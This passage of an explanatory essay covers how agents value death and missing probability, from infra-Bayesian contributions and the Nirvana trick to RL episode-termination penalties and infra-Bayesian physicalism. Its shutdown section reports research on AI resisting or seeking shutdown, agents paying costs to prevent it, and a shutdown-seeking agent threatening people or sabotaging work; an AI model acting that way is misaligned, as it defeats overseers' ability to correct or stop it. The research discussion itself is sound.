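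### Contributions and the worst-case rule

Infra-Bayesianism also begins with ignorance. In another interview with Filan, Kosoy explains that the world is too complex for any of an agent's hypotheses to describe exactly, partly because the world contains the agent. A hypothesis can still describe one property of the world. If the world is an endless sequence of bits, for example, a hypothesis might specify that every even-numbered bit is 0 and leave the odd-numbered bits open. Its credal set contains every distribution in which the even-numbered bits are certain to be 0, and the agent plans for the worst of them.

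The theory then lets the probabilities fall short of 1. A contribution θ gives each outcome x a weight θ(x) ≥ 0, and the weights sum to at most 1. Its expected loss is

E_θ[L] = Σ θ(x) · L(x).

An ultracontribution Θ, which *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* calls a supracontribution, is a non-empty, closed and convex set of contributions. If it contains a contribution, it also contains every contribution with smaller weights. Its expected loss is the largest in the set,

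E_Θ[L] = max E_θ[L], over all θ in Θ,

and the agent chooses the policy for which this worst case is smallest. The condition about smaller weights admits a great many contributions, including one that gives every outcome a weight of 0. With non-negative losses, they make no difference to the choice, because reducing a weight can't raise the expected loss.

Ordinary learning can also leave weights that sum to less than 1. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, by Diffractor and Vanessa (the online names of Appel and Kosoy), gives the example of an agent that sees the result of a fair coin toss and then calls "heads" or "tails". It doesn't know which of two environments it is in. In the first, it gets a reward of 1 for calling the coin correctly and 0 otherwise. In the second, it gets 0.5 whatever it calls if the coin shows tails, but if the coin shows heads, it gets 1 for calling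 "tails" and 0 for calling "heads". Before the toss, its best plan is to call "tails" whatever the coin shows, which guarantees an expected reward of at least 0.5. Calling the coin correctly guarantees only 0.25.

Once the coin has come up heads, only half the original weight remains. If the agent forgets the other half, the two calls look equally good, because each would earn 1 in one environment and 0 in the other. To stick to its plan, the agent must remember that the tails branch was worth 0.5 in the first environment and 0.25 in the second. Calling "heads" then totals 1 and 0.25, while calling "tails" totals 0.5 and 0.75, so "tails" still has the better worst case, 0.5 against 0.25. The missing half here is a branch that didn't occur, and its value enters the theory as a separate constant.

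Without such a constant, missing probability adds 0 to the expected loss. Infra-Bayesian losses run upwards from 0, so 0 is the best possible loss. Missing probability also adds 0 to the value in AIXI's formula, but 0 is the worst value there because rewards usually run from 0 to 1.

Where we set 0 on the loss scale therefore matters here too. Suppose policy A leads to a loss of 0.3 for certain, while policy B puts a weight of 0.5 on a loss of 0.5 and no weight on anything else. A has an expected loss of 0.3 and B has 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the agent chooses B, although the only outcome B can lead to is worse than A's. If we subtract 0.2 from both losses, A has an expected loss of 0.1 and B has 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, so the agent chooses A. The preference switches when the amount subtracted passes 0.1, where both policies have an expected loss of 0.2.

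If the designer subtracts 0.5 or more, the agent becomes indifferent between the two policies. A's loss is now −0.2 or lower and B's is 0 or lower, but both ultracontributions contain the contribution whose weights are all 0. That contribution's expected loss is 0, so the worst case for both policies is exactly 0. The worst-case rule distinguishes between losses only when they are above 0, and even then a shift can change the agent's choice.

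### Nirvana

Treating missing probability as the best outcome solves a problem that arises when something in the environment predicts the agent, though it looks reckless. In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take only a closed box, or take it along with a second box that always contains a thousand dollars. Before the agent chooses, a very reliable predictor puts a million dollars in the closed box if it expects the agent to take only that box, and leaves it empty otherwise. An agent that takes only the closed box gets a million dollars, and one that takes both gets a thousand.

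An infra-Bayesian agent can't include its own decision in its description of the predictor, so it allows for either prediction. Let the loss run from 0 for winning both the million dollars and the thousand dollars to 1 for winning nothing. Winning only the million then has a loss of about 0.001, and winning only the thousand has a loss of about 0.999.

| Policy | Loss if the prediction was one box | Loss if the prediction was both boxes | Worst case | Worst case if wrong predictions are missing probability |
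|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 0.001 | 1 | 1 | 0.001 |
| Take both boxes | 0 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 |

If the agent allows for wrong predictions, the worst case of taking one box is an empty box, so it takes both. It can avoid this by turning wrong predictions into missing probability. Taking one box after a prediction of both then counts as a loss of 0 instead of 1, so it no longer determines the worst case, and the agent takes one box.

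Diffractor and Vanessa Kosoy call this the Nirvana trick, because in the original version an agent that falsifies a prediction enters a state of very high or infinite reward. Kosoy tells Filan that the agent can consistently believe in such a state because, with a good predictor, it will never see a prediction fail. Because the reward is so high, a wrong prediction is never the worst case. If wrong predictions instead had a loss of 1, both policies would have a worst-case loss of 1, and the agent would have no reason to prefer either.

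An infinite reward is the best outcome no matter where the designer puts 0. However, a policy that chooses at random may have some chance of falsifying a prediction, and any nonzero chance of an infinite reward makes the expected reward infinite, so the infinite version works only for deterministic policies. The other version gives a reward of 1, on a scale from 0 to 1, in every later cycle. Diffractor and Vanessa found it more elegant and closer to learning theory, although it covers fewer decision problems.

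Kosoy later found a more natural form of the trick, which had looked ad hoc at first. If an event is impossible, its set of probability distributions is empty, and the minimum utility over an empty set is infinity. With contributions, the corresponding object is the smallest ultracontribution, whose only member gives every outcome a weight of 0. In *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism*, the model of the environment returns this object when an action deviates from the predicted policy. The object's expected loss is 0, so this version of the trick depends on the choice of zero point, as policies A and B did.

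The device works only if the agent's actions would expose a wrong prediction. Kosoy and Filan discuss a version of Newcomb's problem with a transparent box, which the predictor fills only if it expects the agent to leave the thousand dollars behind on seeing the million. Suppose it wrongly expects the agent to take both, and leaves the box empty. The agent never sees a full box, so it can't prove the prediction wrong. No probability is missing to mark the empty box as impossible, so it stays in the worst case. If the predictor instead considers what the agent would do on seeing an empty box, the agent can prove it wrong by acting differently, and the device works. Kosoy calls the condition that separates these cases pseudocausality. It excludes problems in which the outcome depends on what the agent would do in a situation that has probability 0.

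### What the agent has to know about the missing part

The choice between policies A and B depends on what B's missing half of the probability represents. In the table, 0.5 is the worst loss among the outcomes the agent can describe, and a designer who reads the missing half as death gives death a loss of 1. The last column subtracts 0.2 from every numerical loss, including the loss for death.

| Policy and reading | Expected loss | After subtracting 0.2 |
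|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| B, missing half is death | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| B, missing half is ignorance | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| B, missing half is impossible | 0.25 | 0.15 |

An agent that interprets the missing half of the probability as death needs an explicit loss for death, and if all the other losses are shifted, that one must be shifted with them. An agent that interprets it as ignorance needs a complete list of the outcomes that could follow, because it assigns the missing half the loss of the worst one. It can treat death as the worst outcome only if death is on that list.

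Reading missing probability as impossibility is safe only if the missing cases can't happen. Suppose B is the mine shaft and the missing half of its probability is the flood. An agent that mistakes the flood for a contradiction gives B an expected loss of 0.25 and goes down the shaft. Raising the loss of every outcome it can describe makes B look even better compared with A. Unlike AIXI, an infra-Bayesian agent therefore can't represent its death as missing probability. Its hypotheses must include death as an ordinary outcome with its own weight and loss.

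## How large should the loss for death be?

People who use reinforcement learning to train robots by trial and error have to settle this question in practice. They call each attempt at a task an episode, and the episode ends if the robot falls over. As with AIXI, the end has a loss of 0 unless the designer chooses another number.

### The threshold set by a cost per step

Suppose an agent has a loss of *c* for every step it lives, and a discount factor δ, so that a loss *n* steps away counts δⁿ times as much as one now. If the agent lives on forever without reaching its goal, its total loss is

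c + cδ + cδ² + … = c/(1 − δ).

With c = 0.1 and δ = 0.99, the total is 10. If the one-off loss *K* for death is less than 10, the agent does better to die at once than to go on like this.

*Analyzing and Bridging the Gap between Maximizing Total Reward and Discounted Reward* (2024) covers the case in which every step has the same reward and the end has a value of its own. In terms of losses, an agent that dies after *m* steps has a total of

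c(1 − δᵐ)/(1 − δ) + δᵐK = c/(1 − δ) + δᵐ · (K − c/(1 − δ)).

Only the last term depends on when the agent dies. If K is below the threshold, that term is negative and the agent wants to die as soon as possible.

| Loss for death (K) | Die at once | Die after 100 steps | Never die |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 9.27 | 10 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 12 | 12 | 10.73 | 10 |

The paper recommends that designers lower the value of an episode's end when rewards are positive, so that the agent avoids ending the episode, and raise it when rewards are negative, so that the agent ends it sooner. Raising the value suits a maze with a penalty for each step, but not a robot whose episode ends in a fall.

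The threshold rises as the agent discounts future losses less, from 10 at δ = 0.99 to 100 at δ = 0.999. It falls if the agent can reach a goal, because the losses from living stop there. At δ = 0.99, walking to a goal 50 steps away gives a total discounted loss of 10 × (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) ≈ 3.95, so the agent prefers walking there to certain death if K is above 3.95.

K has to be larger to make the agent refuse a risk of death. Suppose a shortcut reaches the same goal in 10 steps, with a loss of 0.96, but has a 10 per cent chance of killing the agent at the start. The agent refuses the shortcut only if K is above 30.9. If the chance is 1 per cent, K has to be above 300. No finite K makes the agent refuse every risk, however small.

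### What happens when nobody chooses the number

Robotics engineers usually deal with the problem by changing the loss of living. *Design and Control of a Bipedal Robotic Character* (2025) ends a training episode when the robot's head or torso touches the ground, and adds a survival reward to every step so that the robot doesn't seek this ending early in training. *HuMBLE* (2026) also uses a constant survival reward, partly to keep the total reward positive. In the example above, a survival reward of 0.15 per step changes the loss of each step from 0.1 to −0.05. Living forever then has a loss of −5, so death is the worse outcome even if its loss stays at 0.

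Without such a bonus, training can settle on death even when a better policy exists. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) mapped how the total loss from balancing a simulated inverted pendulum varies with the controller's settings. When episodes ended early and losses were positive, the map had an additional low point where the controller drove the pendulum out of bounds, which avoided further losses. A training method that improves the controller in small steps can get stuck there.

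The bias is harder to notice when the agent learns its rewards from examples. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) trains a classifier, the discriminator, to estimate the probability *q* that a step came from an expert's demonstration rather than from the agent, and the agent's reward rises with *q*. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, point out that the formula for turning *q* into a reward also determines whether the agent gains by prolonging the episode or by ending it. The agent gains by prolonging the episode if the reward is −log(1 − *q*), which is never negative, and by ending it if the reward is log *q*, which is never positive.

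The example has a start, a midpoint and a goal. The expert goes straight to the goal through the midpoint, while a dawdling agent returns once from the midpoint to the start before it finishes. A fully trained discriminator gives the step to the midpoint q = 1/2 and the step to the goal q = 2/3. The step back has q = 0, because the expert never takes it. With a reward of −log(1 − q) in base 10, these steps earn 0.301, 0.477 and 0. At a discount factor of δ = 0.99, the expert's route earns 0.77 and the dawdler's earns 1.06, so the agent earns more by dawdling than by copying the expert. The expert's route would earn more only if the reward for reaching the midpoint were less than about 2 per cent of the reward for reaching the goal, and here it is 63 per cent.

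Kostrikov and colleagues then measured how much of an agent's success could come from this bias alone. They fixed the discriminator at q = 0.5 for every step, so the agent saw no demonstrations and received the same positive reward whatever it did. The agent still scored about 1000 on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to stay upright. This was roughly a third of the expert's score, and better than an agent trained to copy the expert's actions directly.

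The same always-positive reward failed on a task that should end quickly. A simulated robot arm had to reach one of three blocks in as few frames as possible, or push one block next to another. People wearing virtual reality headsets recorded 600 demonstrations. With this reward and a value of 0 for ended episodes, the arm completely failed to learn the demonstrated behaviour. Kostrikov and colleagues fixed this by having the discriminator score endings as well. The agent receives a learned reward *r* in every step after the end, so the ending adds δr/(1 − δ) to its total. With this change, the arm learned quickly from the same kind of demonstrations.

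They found that calculating the value directly from the formula was much less stable than letting the agent learn it step by step. *LS-IQ* (2023) nevertheless calculates the value of the ended state directly, as r/(1 − δ). It sets r to the highest possible reward for endings in the expert's data and to the lowest possible reward for endings in the agent's own data.

*DERAIL* (2020) tests for the bias with two tasks. In both, an agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or enter a third state that ends the episode. Every step earns +1 in one task and −1 in the other. An algorithm that always tries to end the episode does very well when steps earn −1 but fails when they earn +1, so a good score on one task doesn't rule out the bias.

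Researchers still run into this problem. *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (2026) describes manipulation tasks that end on success, where agents with positive learned rewards stay alive and never finish. The remedy subtracts the maximum reward from the reward at every step, which penalizes staying alive. On a walking task, the same subtraction would make falling over attractive.

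*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) examines an agent that learns from an expert's emergency stops while keeping close to an earlier policy. In one experiment the stops carried no penalty, but each one ended the episode. The agent still learned to avoid stops above all else, because a stop, like death, cut it off from all later rewards, and its success rate at the task collapsed. The paper's remedy is to end the episode but still count the value of the state that would have come next.

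Some training methods in effect average only over the cases in which the agent survives. In contrastive reinforcement learning, for example, agents learn which futures tend to follow an action by comparing real futures with unrelated ones. *Arrive and Survive* (2026) shows that such methods systematically overestimate how well risky actions reach their goals because they ignore the probability of survival. The paper corrects both the value estimates and the choice of actions for this. In navigation and walking tasks, the corrected agents survived more often and also reached more goals. The only extra information they needed was whether an episode had ended in failure.

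### The smallest penalty that makes an agent safe

A designer can make the agent avoid death whenever possible by choosing a huge K, but an oversized penalty slows learning and can outweigh the rest of the task. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, therefore looked for the smallest penalty that makes the best policy safe. They call a policy safe if it has the lowest achievable probability of an unsafe ending from every state.

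In the paper's main example, an agent starts between a trap and a middle square, with the goal beyond the middle square. Each ordinary step has a loss of 1, with no discounting. If moves never fail, the safe route has a total loss of 2. The agent therefore walks into the trap if doing so has the ordinary loss of 1, and goes to the goal if entering the trap has a loss above 2.

Now let each move fail with probability *p*. At the start a failed move takes the agent in the opposite direction, and in the middle square it leaves the agent where it is. Reaching the goal from the middle square then takes 1/(1 − p) steps on average, so the loss for the trap has to be more than 1 + 1/(1 − p).

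The general formula of Nangue Tasse and colleagues uses two properties of the environment. The diameter is the largest expected number of steps that any policy takes to reach an ending from any state, if it always reaches one eventually. Controllability measures how much the choice of policy changes the probability of a safe ending. It is the smallest difference between any two policies, with each pair compared at the state where they differ most. The penalty is

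(highest reward − lowest reward) × diameter / controllability,

or the worst ordinary loss if that is larger. A safe policy can cost more along the way, by an amount that grows with the diameter. In return it lowers the probability of an unsafe ending, and the smaller this reduction, the larger the penalty has to be. The table applies the formula to the example.

| Probability that a move fails | Diameter | Controllability | Penalty from the formula | Penalty this task needs |
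|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 0.2 | 10 | 2.67 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.8 | 12.5 | 11 |

In the last row, a penalty equal to the diameter alone would be too small, which agrees with the failures the paper reports when moves rarely succeed. The middle row conflicts with the original theorem, which claimed that any penalty smaller than the formula's makes the best policy unsafe. At p = 0.4, a penalty of 5 is half what the formula gives, yet the agent still heads for the middle square. In a later version of *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2024) replaced the exact threshold with a lower and an upper bound. They also showed that accurately estimating the smallest safe penalty is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in large environments.

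Their practical algorithm avoids the calculation by tracking the highest and lowest values the agent has estimated for any state and using the difference as the penalty. In a grid with lava, where random moves replaced the agent's own a quarter of the time, small fixed penalties led to unsafe policies and large ones to slow learning, while the learned penalty balanced safety and learning speed well. In a harder simulated task, a robot had to drive to a goal among obstacles, and any collision ended the episode with a reward of −1. Three standard algorithms, two of them designed to respect safety limits, took risky short routes and collided often. The learned penalty greatly reduced collisions, but the robot also earned less reward. *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026) presents the same rule as a method that adds nothing for the designer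 to tune.

The loss has to be larger if death can come some time after the mistake that makes it inevitable, because the agent discounts later losses. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) gives the example of a car moving too fast to stop before it hits a pedestrian. If disaster can come up to *H* steps after the fatal action, the agent may discount the loss by a factor of δᴴ when it chooses, so the loss has to be 1/δᴴ times as large. With rewards between −0.1 and 0 and δ = 0.99, the paper's condition requires a total loss above 10/0.99ᴴ. This is 10 when death is immediate, 11.06 when it can take 10 steps and 27.3 when it can take 100. The result assumes that the effects of actions are deterministic and that a safe action leads to a state from which the agent can stay safe forever. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) also proves that there is a finite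 threshold above which the penalised agent behaves exactly as if failure were forbidden. The threshold depends on the longest time to failure, the rewards and the discount rate.

These thresholds are for designers who want as little risk of death as possible. Others would accept some risk in exchange for better performance, and they can derive the loss for death from the risk they accept. *RVI-SAC* (2024) lets the designer choose how often a walking robot may fall, then finds the penalty per fall that keeps the robot near that rate.

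### What accepted risks reveal

Economists also estimate how much people value their own lives by looking at the small risks they accept for money, rather than by asking what avoiding certain death is worth to them. If workers demand 800 dollars for an extra 1-in-10,000 risk of death, they trade risk for money at a rate of 8 million dollars per death, which economists call the value of a statistical life.

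To turn this rate into a utility, they need a number for being alive as well as one for spending money. Death has utility 0, and a common form for the utility of a year with consumption *x* is

u(x) = b − 1/x.

The term −1/x makes each extra dollar worth less than the one before, but it is negative at every level of consumption x. If b were 0, death would be better than any life. With a positive b, a year of life is better than death if x is above 1/b. Like a survival reward, b affects only choices that change how long the person can expect to live.

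Suppose the worker consumes 40,000 dollars a year and expects to live 40 more years, with no discounting. If a statistical life is valued at 8 million dollars, each year of life is worth 200,000 dollars, or five times a year's consumption. Let x = 1 stand for 40,000 dollars. The value of a year in units of consumption is its utility divided by the utility of one more unit, u(x)/u′(x) = bx² − x. At x = 1 this is b − 1, which must equal 5, so b = 6. In this model, living is better than death as long as the worker consumes more than about 6,700 dollars a year, a sixth of 40,000. The worker loses 40 × (6 − 1) = 200 units of utility by dying.

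If consumption doubles, the value of a year of life rises from 5 to 6 × 4 − 2 = 22 units, or from $200,000 to $880,000. Hall and Jones (2007) use this kind of preference to explain why health takes up a growing share of spending as a country gets richer. A third car adds little utility, but extra years of life don't lose value in the same way.

The method gives a fairly reliable number for small risks at the worker's usual standard of living, if the worker understands the risk and has a real choice. It is much less reliable for finding the standard of living at which life stops being better than death. If the utility is b + ln x instead, the same 800 dollars gives b = 5 and a break-even level of about 270 dollars a year. Both formulas fit the worker's choice about the job, but their break-even levels differ by a factor of 25. We therefore can't infer from that choice which lives, if any,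 are worse than death. Health economists ask people about this directly.

### Why an infinite loss doesn't work

Assigning death an infinite loss, on the grounds that no payment compensates for it, conflicts with the continuity axiom, one of the assumptions from which decision theorists derive numerical utilities. Under this axiom, if an agent prefers A to B and B to C, there is some probability p, strictly between 0 and 1, at which it is indifferent between B for certain and a gamble that gives A with probability p and C with probability 1 − p. The traveller who equated Bangkok with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff satisfied this axiom.

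Suppose a person can eat stale bread at home or cross the road to buy fresh bread, with some chance of being killed by a car on the way. If the loss for death is infinite, that chance gives the trip an infinite expected loss, however small it is, so staying at home is always better. People cross roads for bread, which suggests that their loss for death is finite, even if it is very large.

If an agent assigns an infinite loss to its own death, any option with some risk of death has an infinite expected loss. Even staying at home has some risk, because the roof might fall in. If every available option is like this, the agent can't rank them. A designer could repair this by making the agent compare the probabilities of death first and consider everything else only to break ties. But exact ties are rare, so the agent would rarely consider anything else. A mining robot built this way would abandon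 a trapped miner to reduce its own risk of death from 0.0010001 to 0.001, then use the rest of its battery looking for further reductions.

The designer might then let the robot ignore any risk below one in a million. The robot can work again, but after taking a million risks just under the limit, it has a 63 per cent chance of being dead. A finite loss doesn't have this flaw, because small risks add up in the expected loss. It also gives advocates of an infinite loss most of what they want. With K = 1,000,000, the agent refuses a one-in-a-million risk for any gain below 1, but accepts it to prevent a loss of 2.

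A finite penalty can still make an agent just as single-minded. Nangue Tasse and colleagues define a safe policy as one that minimises the probability of an unsafe ending, even if the agent does worse at its task, and their penalty is large enough to enforce this. They acknowledge that their agents are very risk-averse and that designers may want smaller penalties for lesser harms, since breaking a vase is less bad than hitting a baby.

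### Setting the loss of shutdown on purpose

A large loss for death is dangerous in an artificial agent that people may need to switch off, because it gives the agent a reason to resist. One proposal is to make the agent indifferent by giving shutdown the same loss as continuing. In the first table this is the row with K = 10, where the total is the same whenever the agent's life ends. The agent then has no reason to prevent or cause its shutdown.

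The main objection is that a small change can end the agent's indifference between living on and shutdown. If the agent finds a way to cut its loss per step from 0.1 to 0.09, living on carries a total loss of 9, and it would accept a further loss of up to 1 to avoid a shutdown that carries a loss of 10. If the loss per step rises to 0.11, it would accept the same further loss to bring the shutdown about. Thornley (2024) proves three theorems in *The shutdown problem* which suggest that the difficulty is general. Agents that satisfy some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of their shutdown button, even when they must accept a loss to do so. According to an earlier abstract of the paper, more patient agents will accept greater losses. At δ = 0.999, the same change of 0.01 per step would lead the agent to accept a loss of up to 10 instead of 1.

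A defender of indifference can reply that the loss for shutdown need not be fixed, because the designer can recalculate it so that it always equals the agent's current estimate of the loss from continuing. The agent then has no reason to resist shutdown, but it also has no reason to repair a broken shutdown button. The remedy for emergency stops described above works similarly, since the training still counts the value of the state after the stop.

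Another reply is to drop the assumption that the agent can compare every pair of outcomes. An agent that is indifferent between shutdown and continuing will prefer to continue as soon as continuing gets slightly better. An agent that can't compare the two may remain undecided after a small improvement, as a person may be unable to choose between two careers even after the salary in one rises slightly. No single loss for shutdown can describe such an agent, because any two losses are either equal or one is larger.

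Goldstein and Robinson's *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) goes further and proposes making shutdown the agent's only final goal, so that shutdown has the lowest loss of any outcome. They argue that designers could build such an agent with reinforcement learning. Most goals give an agent reasons to stay alive and gather resources, and Goldstein and Robinson expect this goal to avoid some of the dangers that result. The agent would also act as a tripwire, because if it became able to escape its controls, it would use that ability to switch itself off, and people would learn what it could do. Martin and colleagues had suggested something similar for AIXI with negative rewards.

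The main objection, which Goldstein and Robinson attribute to Soares and colleagues (2015), is that the agent would manipulate people into shutting it down, perhaps by threatening or harming them until they did. Goldstein and Robinson argue that their proposal can meet this challenge. People can end the threat by giving the agent the shutdown it wants, whereas giving in would be far more dangerous if it wanted money or power. They can also promise to shut it down once it has finished a useful task.

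That promise works only if finishing the task gets the agent shut down with the least loss. Suppose the agent loses 0.1 per step, shutdown carries no loss, and the task takes 50 steps, while sabotage would make people switch it off after 5. With δ = 0.99, the agent's total loss is 3.95 from the task and 0.49 from sabotage. The designer would have to raise the loss from sabotage by more than 3.46, which requires knowing in advance what the agent might do. If the agent also expects people to restart it later, it has a reason to stop them.

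## How does a physicalist agent describe a universe in which it does not run?

AIXI and reinforcement learning robots can represent the end of their observations, but not a universe in which those observations never began. Kosoy and Appel's infra-Bayesian physicalism can describe such a universe because its hypotheses don't start from the agent's observations.

### Bridge rules

Physics describes a mine as atoms or quantum fields, while a robot's camera produces pixels. A Cartesian agent needs extra rules, called bridge rules, to predict the pixels. They specify where in the universe its camera is and how the atoms there translate into brightness values. Kosoy tells Filan that the laws of physics may be simple and elegant, but the translation is "something monstrous". AIXI halves a hypothesis's weight for every extra bit in its description, so the bridge rules count heavily against the true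 description of the world.

A defender of AIXI can reply that this disadvantage is limited. If the bridge rules take up a kilobyte, the agent needs to make only about a kilobyte's worth of mistakes to learn them. Kosoy and Appel answer that practical algorithms can do far worse. An agent that has to find an n-digit password by trial and error needs time exponential in n, although the password adds only n digits to the description of its world. They also find it odd that, before it has any data, a Cartesian agent considers itself about as likely to be a clump of dust in outer space as a robot. It does so because the bridge rules for the two are about equally long.

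An adversary could also exploit the bridge rules. A very capable agent in another universe could simulate the robot's surroundings so that the simulation needed only short bridge rules. The robot would become almost certain that it was in the simulation, and the adversary could then influence the robot's actions in the real mine. Physicalist agents can still face such attacks, but they no longer give the true hypothesis a lower prior for needing longer bridge rules.

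A physicalist agent searches the universe for its own source code, so it needs no bridge rules. A hypothesis can then predict, or fail to predict, that the agent exists. The agent can therefore favour the theory of evolution because it explains how the agent came about, and use the theory to predict that heavy use of antibiotics will produce resistant bacteria.

### Why the loss depends on computations

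The agent also needs something to assign losses to, but each hypothesis has its own set of possible physical states, Φ, which may be arrangements of tennis balls, atoms or quantum fields. A loss defined for atoms has no meaning in a hypothesis about fields. A designer could require every hypothesis to include a translation from its physics into the things the agent cares about, such as paperclips. But this translation is another bridge rule, with the same weakness as the one for the camera. Once a hypothesis includes the translation, adding a law that doubles a constant of nature when all the paperclips are red would make it only slightly longer.

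Kosoy and Appel therefore make the loss depend on computations, because all hypotheses share the same list of programs whatever they assume about physics. To give the agent a goal outside itself, the designer chooses a model in which the goal is defined. In Conway's Game of Life, for example, a simple rule switches the cells of a grid on and off, and small patterns called gliders travel across it. An agent that wants gliders has a low loss if the universe applies this rule to a patch of grid with many gliders in it. The patch must include all the earlier cells that its later cells depend on.

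This choice means that the agent can't prefer a thing to a simulation of it. Filan imagines a quantum universe with a computer that simulates classical physics, and a classical universe with a computer that simulates quantum physics. Kosoy agrees that the loss can't really distinguish them. An agent also can't want chairs if the world is classical and sofas if it is quantum. Anyone who thinks that simulated pain isn't pain will disagree with the theory on this point. Kosoy accepts that some people will object, while others may be glad that they no longer have to ask whether they live in a simulation.

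### Computational universes and manifest facts

A computational universe γ assigns an output to every program considered, and Γ is the set of all such assignments, most of which are wrong. One may have 7 × 9 = 63 and another 7 × 9 = 42, and an agent that hasn't done the multiplication doesn't know which is correct. Each γ assigns outputs even to programs that never finish. Kosoy tells Filan that this does no harm, because no observation could contradict those outputs.

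The manifest facts α are the set of computational universes consistent with the physical world. This set always contains γ, the correct one, because the physical world is always consistent with the truth. The theory describes an outcome as a pair (γ, α) with γ in α, and the agent's loss is a function L(γ, α).

Suppose an agent enters a room that is either red or green, then raises its left hand (0) or its right hand (1). "Red" is the agent's program run on a red room, and "Green" is the same program run on a green room. Each outputs one bit, so Γ contains four computational universes, 00, 01, 10 and 11, where the first digit is Red's output and the second is Green's. Suppose the correct one is 10, so the agent would raise its right hand in a red room and its left hand in a green one. Eight subsets of Γ contain 10, and the table shows six of them.

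| Manifest facts α | What the physical world depends on | Which programs run |
|---|---|---|
| {10} | both outputs | both |
| {10, 11} | Red's output | only Red |
| {00, 10} | Green's output | only Green |
| {01, 10} | whether the two outputs differ | neither by itself |
| {00, 10, 11} | only that the outputs are not 0 and 1 | neither completely |
| {00, 01, 10, 11} = Γ | neither output | none |

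If α = {10, 11}, Red's output is 1 in both members, so the physical world depends on that output being 1. Green's output differs between them, so nothing depends on it. The larger α is, the fewer computations the universe runs.

The set {01, 10} shows that α can hold more information than a list of running programs. An engineer might prove from the agent's code that it would act differently in the two rooms, without working out what it would do in either. Her notebook would then depend on a relation between the outputs, but not on either output alone.

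The empty universe is the case α = Γ, where the physical world is compatible with every possible assignment of outputs because it depends on none of them. An empty α would mean that the physical world was incompatible with every assignment, including the correct one, γ. The theory rules out this contradiction by requiring γ to be in α. The difference affects the agent's choices, because an infra-Bayesian agent treats a contradiction as missing probability, which adds nothing to its expected loss, but treats the empty universe as an ordinary outcome with its own weight and loss.

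Even an empty universe has a correct assignment γ. With γ = 10, Red would output 1 if anything ran it, although nothing does. The four pairs (00, Γ), (01, Γ), (10, Γ) and (11, Γ) therefore all describe empty universes and differ only in what the programs would output if run.

### The bridge transform

A physicalist hypothesis Θ is a joint belief about computational universes γ and physical states x in Φ. Formally, it is an ultracontribution on pairs (γ, x). Suppose there is one program, which outputs 0 or 1, and one lamp, which Θ says is lit if the output is 0 and dark if it is 1. Then Θ allows (0, lit), (1, dark) and any mixture of the two, and gives no weight to (0, dark) or (1, lit).

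This hypothesis doesn't mention α. The bridge transform supplies it by turning Θ into Br(Θ), a set of contributions ω on triples (γ, α, x). A contribution ω belongs to Br(Θ) if it meets two conditions:

1. It gives weight only to triples in which γ is in α.
2. Let s be any rule that replaces each computational universe with another one or leaves it alone. Replace γ with s(γ) in every triple, without changing α or x. Delete the triples in which s(γ) is not in α, then forget α. The remaining weights on pairs (γ, x) must form a contribution in Θ, whichever rule s we chose.

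If s leaves every γ unchanged, the second condition requires ω to agree with what the agent already believed about programs and physics. Other rules s test whether the physical world distinguishes between the members of α. If it doesn't, we can replace the correct outputs with any others in α without changing the physical state, and the hypothesis will still allow the resulting situation.

The triple (0, {0, 1}, lit), in which the lamp is lit and the program doesn't run, fails this test because replacing 0 with 1 gives (1, lit), which the hypothesis rules out. The triple (0, {0}, lit) passes. Since 1 is not in α, we delete this triple when we make the same replacement, which leaves a contribution with no weight, and every ultracontribution contains that contribution. Only the second triple passes, so the program runs.

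Now suppose that the lamp is unplugged, so it is dark whatever the program outputs. The triple (0, {0, 1}, dark) passes because the hypothesis also allows (1, dark), so the program may not be running. But (0, {0}, dark) passes too. In general, if a triple passes, so does the same triple with a smaller α that still contains γ. This original, liberal version of the bridge transform can therefore establish that a program runs, but never that it doesn't.

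Kosoy and Appel's reason for this asymmetry is that any description of the physical world may leave out details. The original theory ranks the empty universe last for the same reason. For example, a wire behind the lamp might carry the program's output although the lamp stays dark, and a description that included the wire would show that the program runs. As Kosoy explains to Filan, even a description in terms of quantum fields may leave something out, so the agent can never be certain that it has reached the last level of detail.

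### Why the agent has to leave the output open

The test works only if the hypothesis allows more than one output for the program. If the agent is certain that the output is 0, its hypothesis excludes 1, so α can only be {0}. The program then counts as running even if the universe contains only an unplugged lamp.

A hypothesis that gives each output a probability of exactly 1/2 has the same problem. If ω gave some weight to output 1 together with α = {0, 1}, replacing every 1 with a 0 would raise the weight of output 0 above 1/2, which the hypothesis doesn't allow. The same argument rules out weight on output 0 with α = {0, 1}. Any contribution in Br(Θ) whose weights sum to 1 therefore describes a universe in which the program runs. To describe a universe in which it doesn't run, a physicalist agent needs a hypothesis that allows every probability for the output, and infra-Bayesianism provides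 such hypotheses.

One could object that this makes whether a program runs depend on what the agent knows, when the theory was supposed to privilege no observer. Kosoy and Appel reply that the agent is part of the physical universe, so once it has learned that the output is 0, its memory depends on that fact, which makes the fact manifest. A second agent that knew this would have to agree. Kosoy and Appel regard this as a possible route to objectivity and leave the formal theory for later work.

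They also acknowledge that most of the support for the bridge transform comes from its mathematical properties. For example, if we forget α in Br(Θ), we recover exactly the belief we started with. Making the hypothesis more precise never adds new possibilities to the result. If we treat the manifest facts as the physical state and apply the transform again, we learn nothing new about which programs run.

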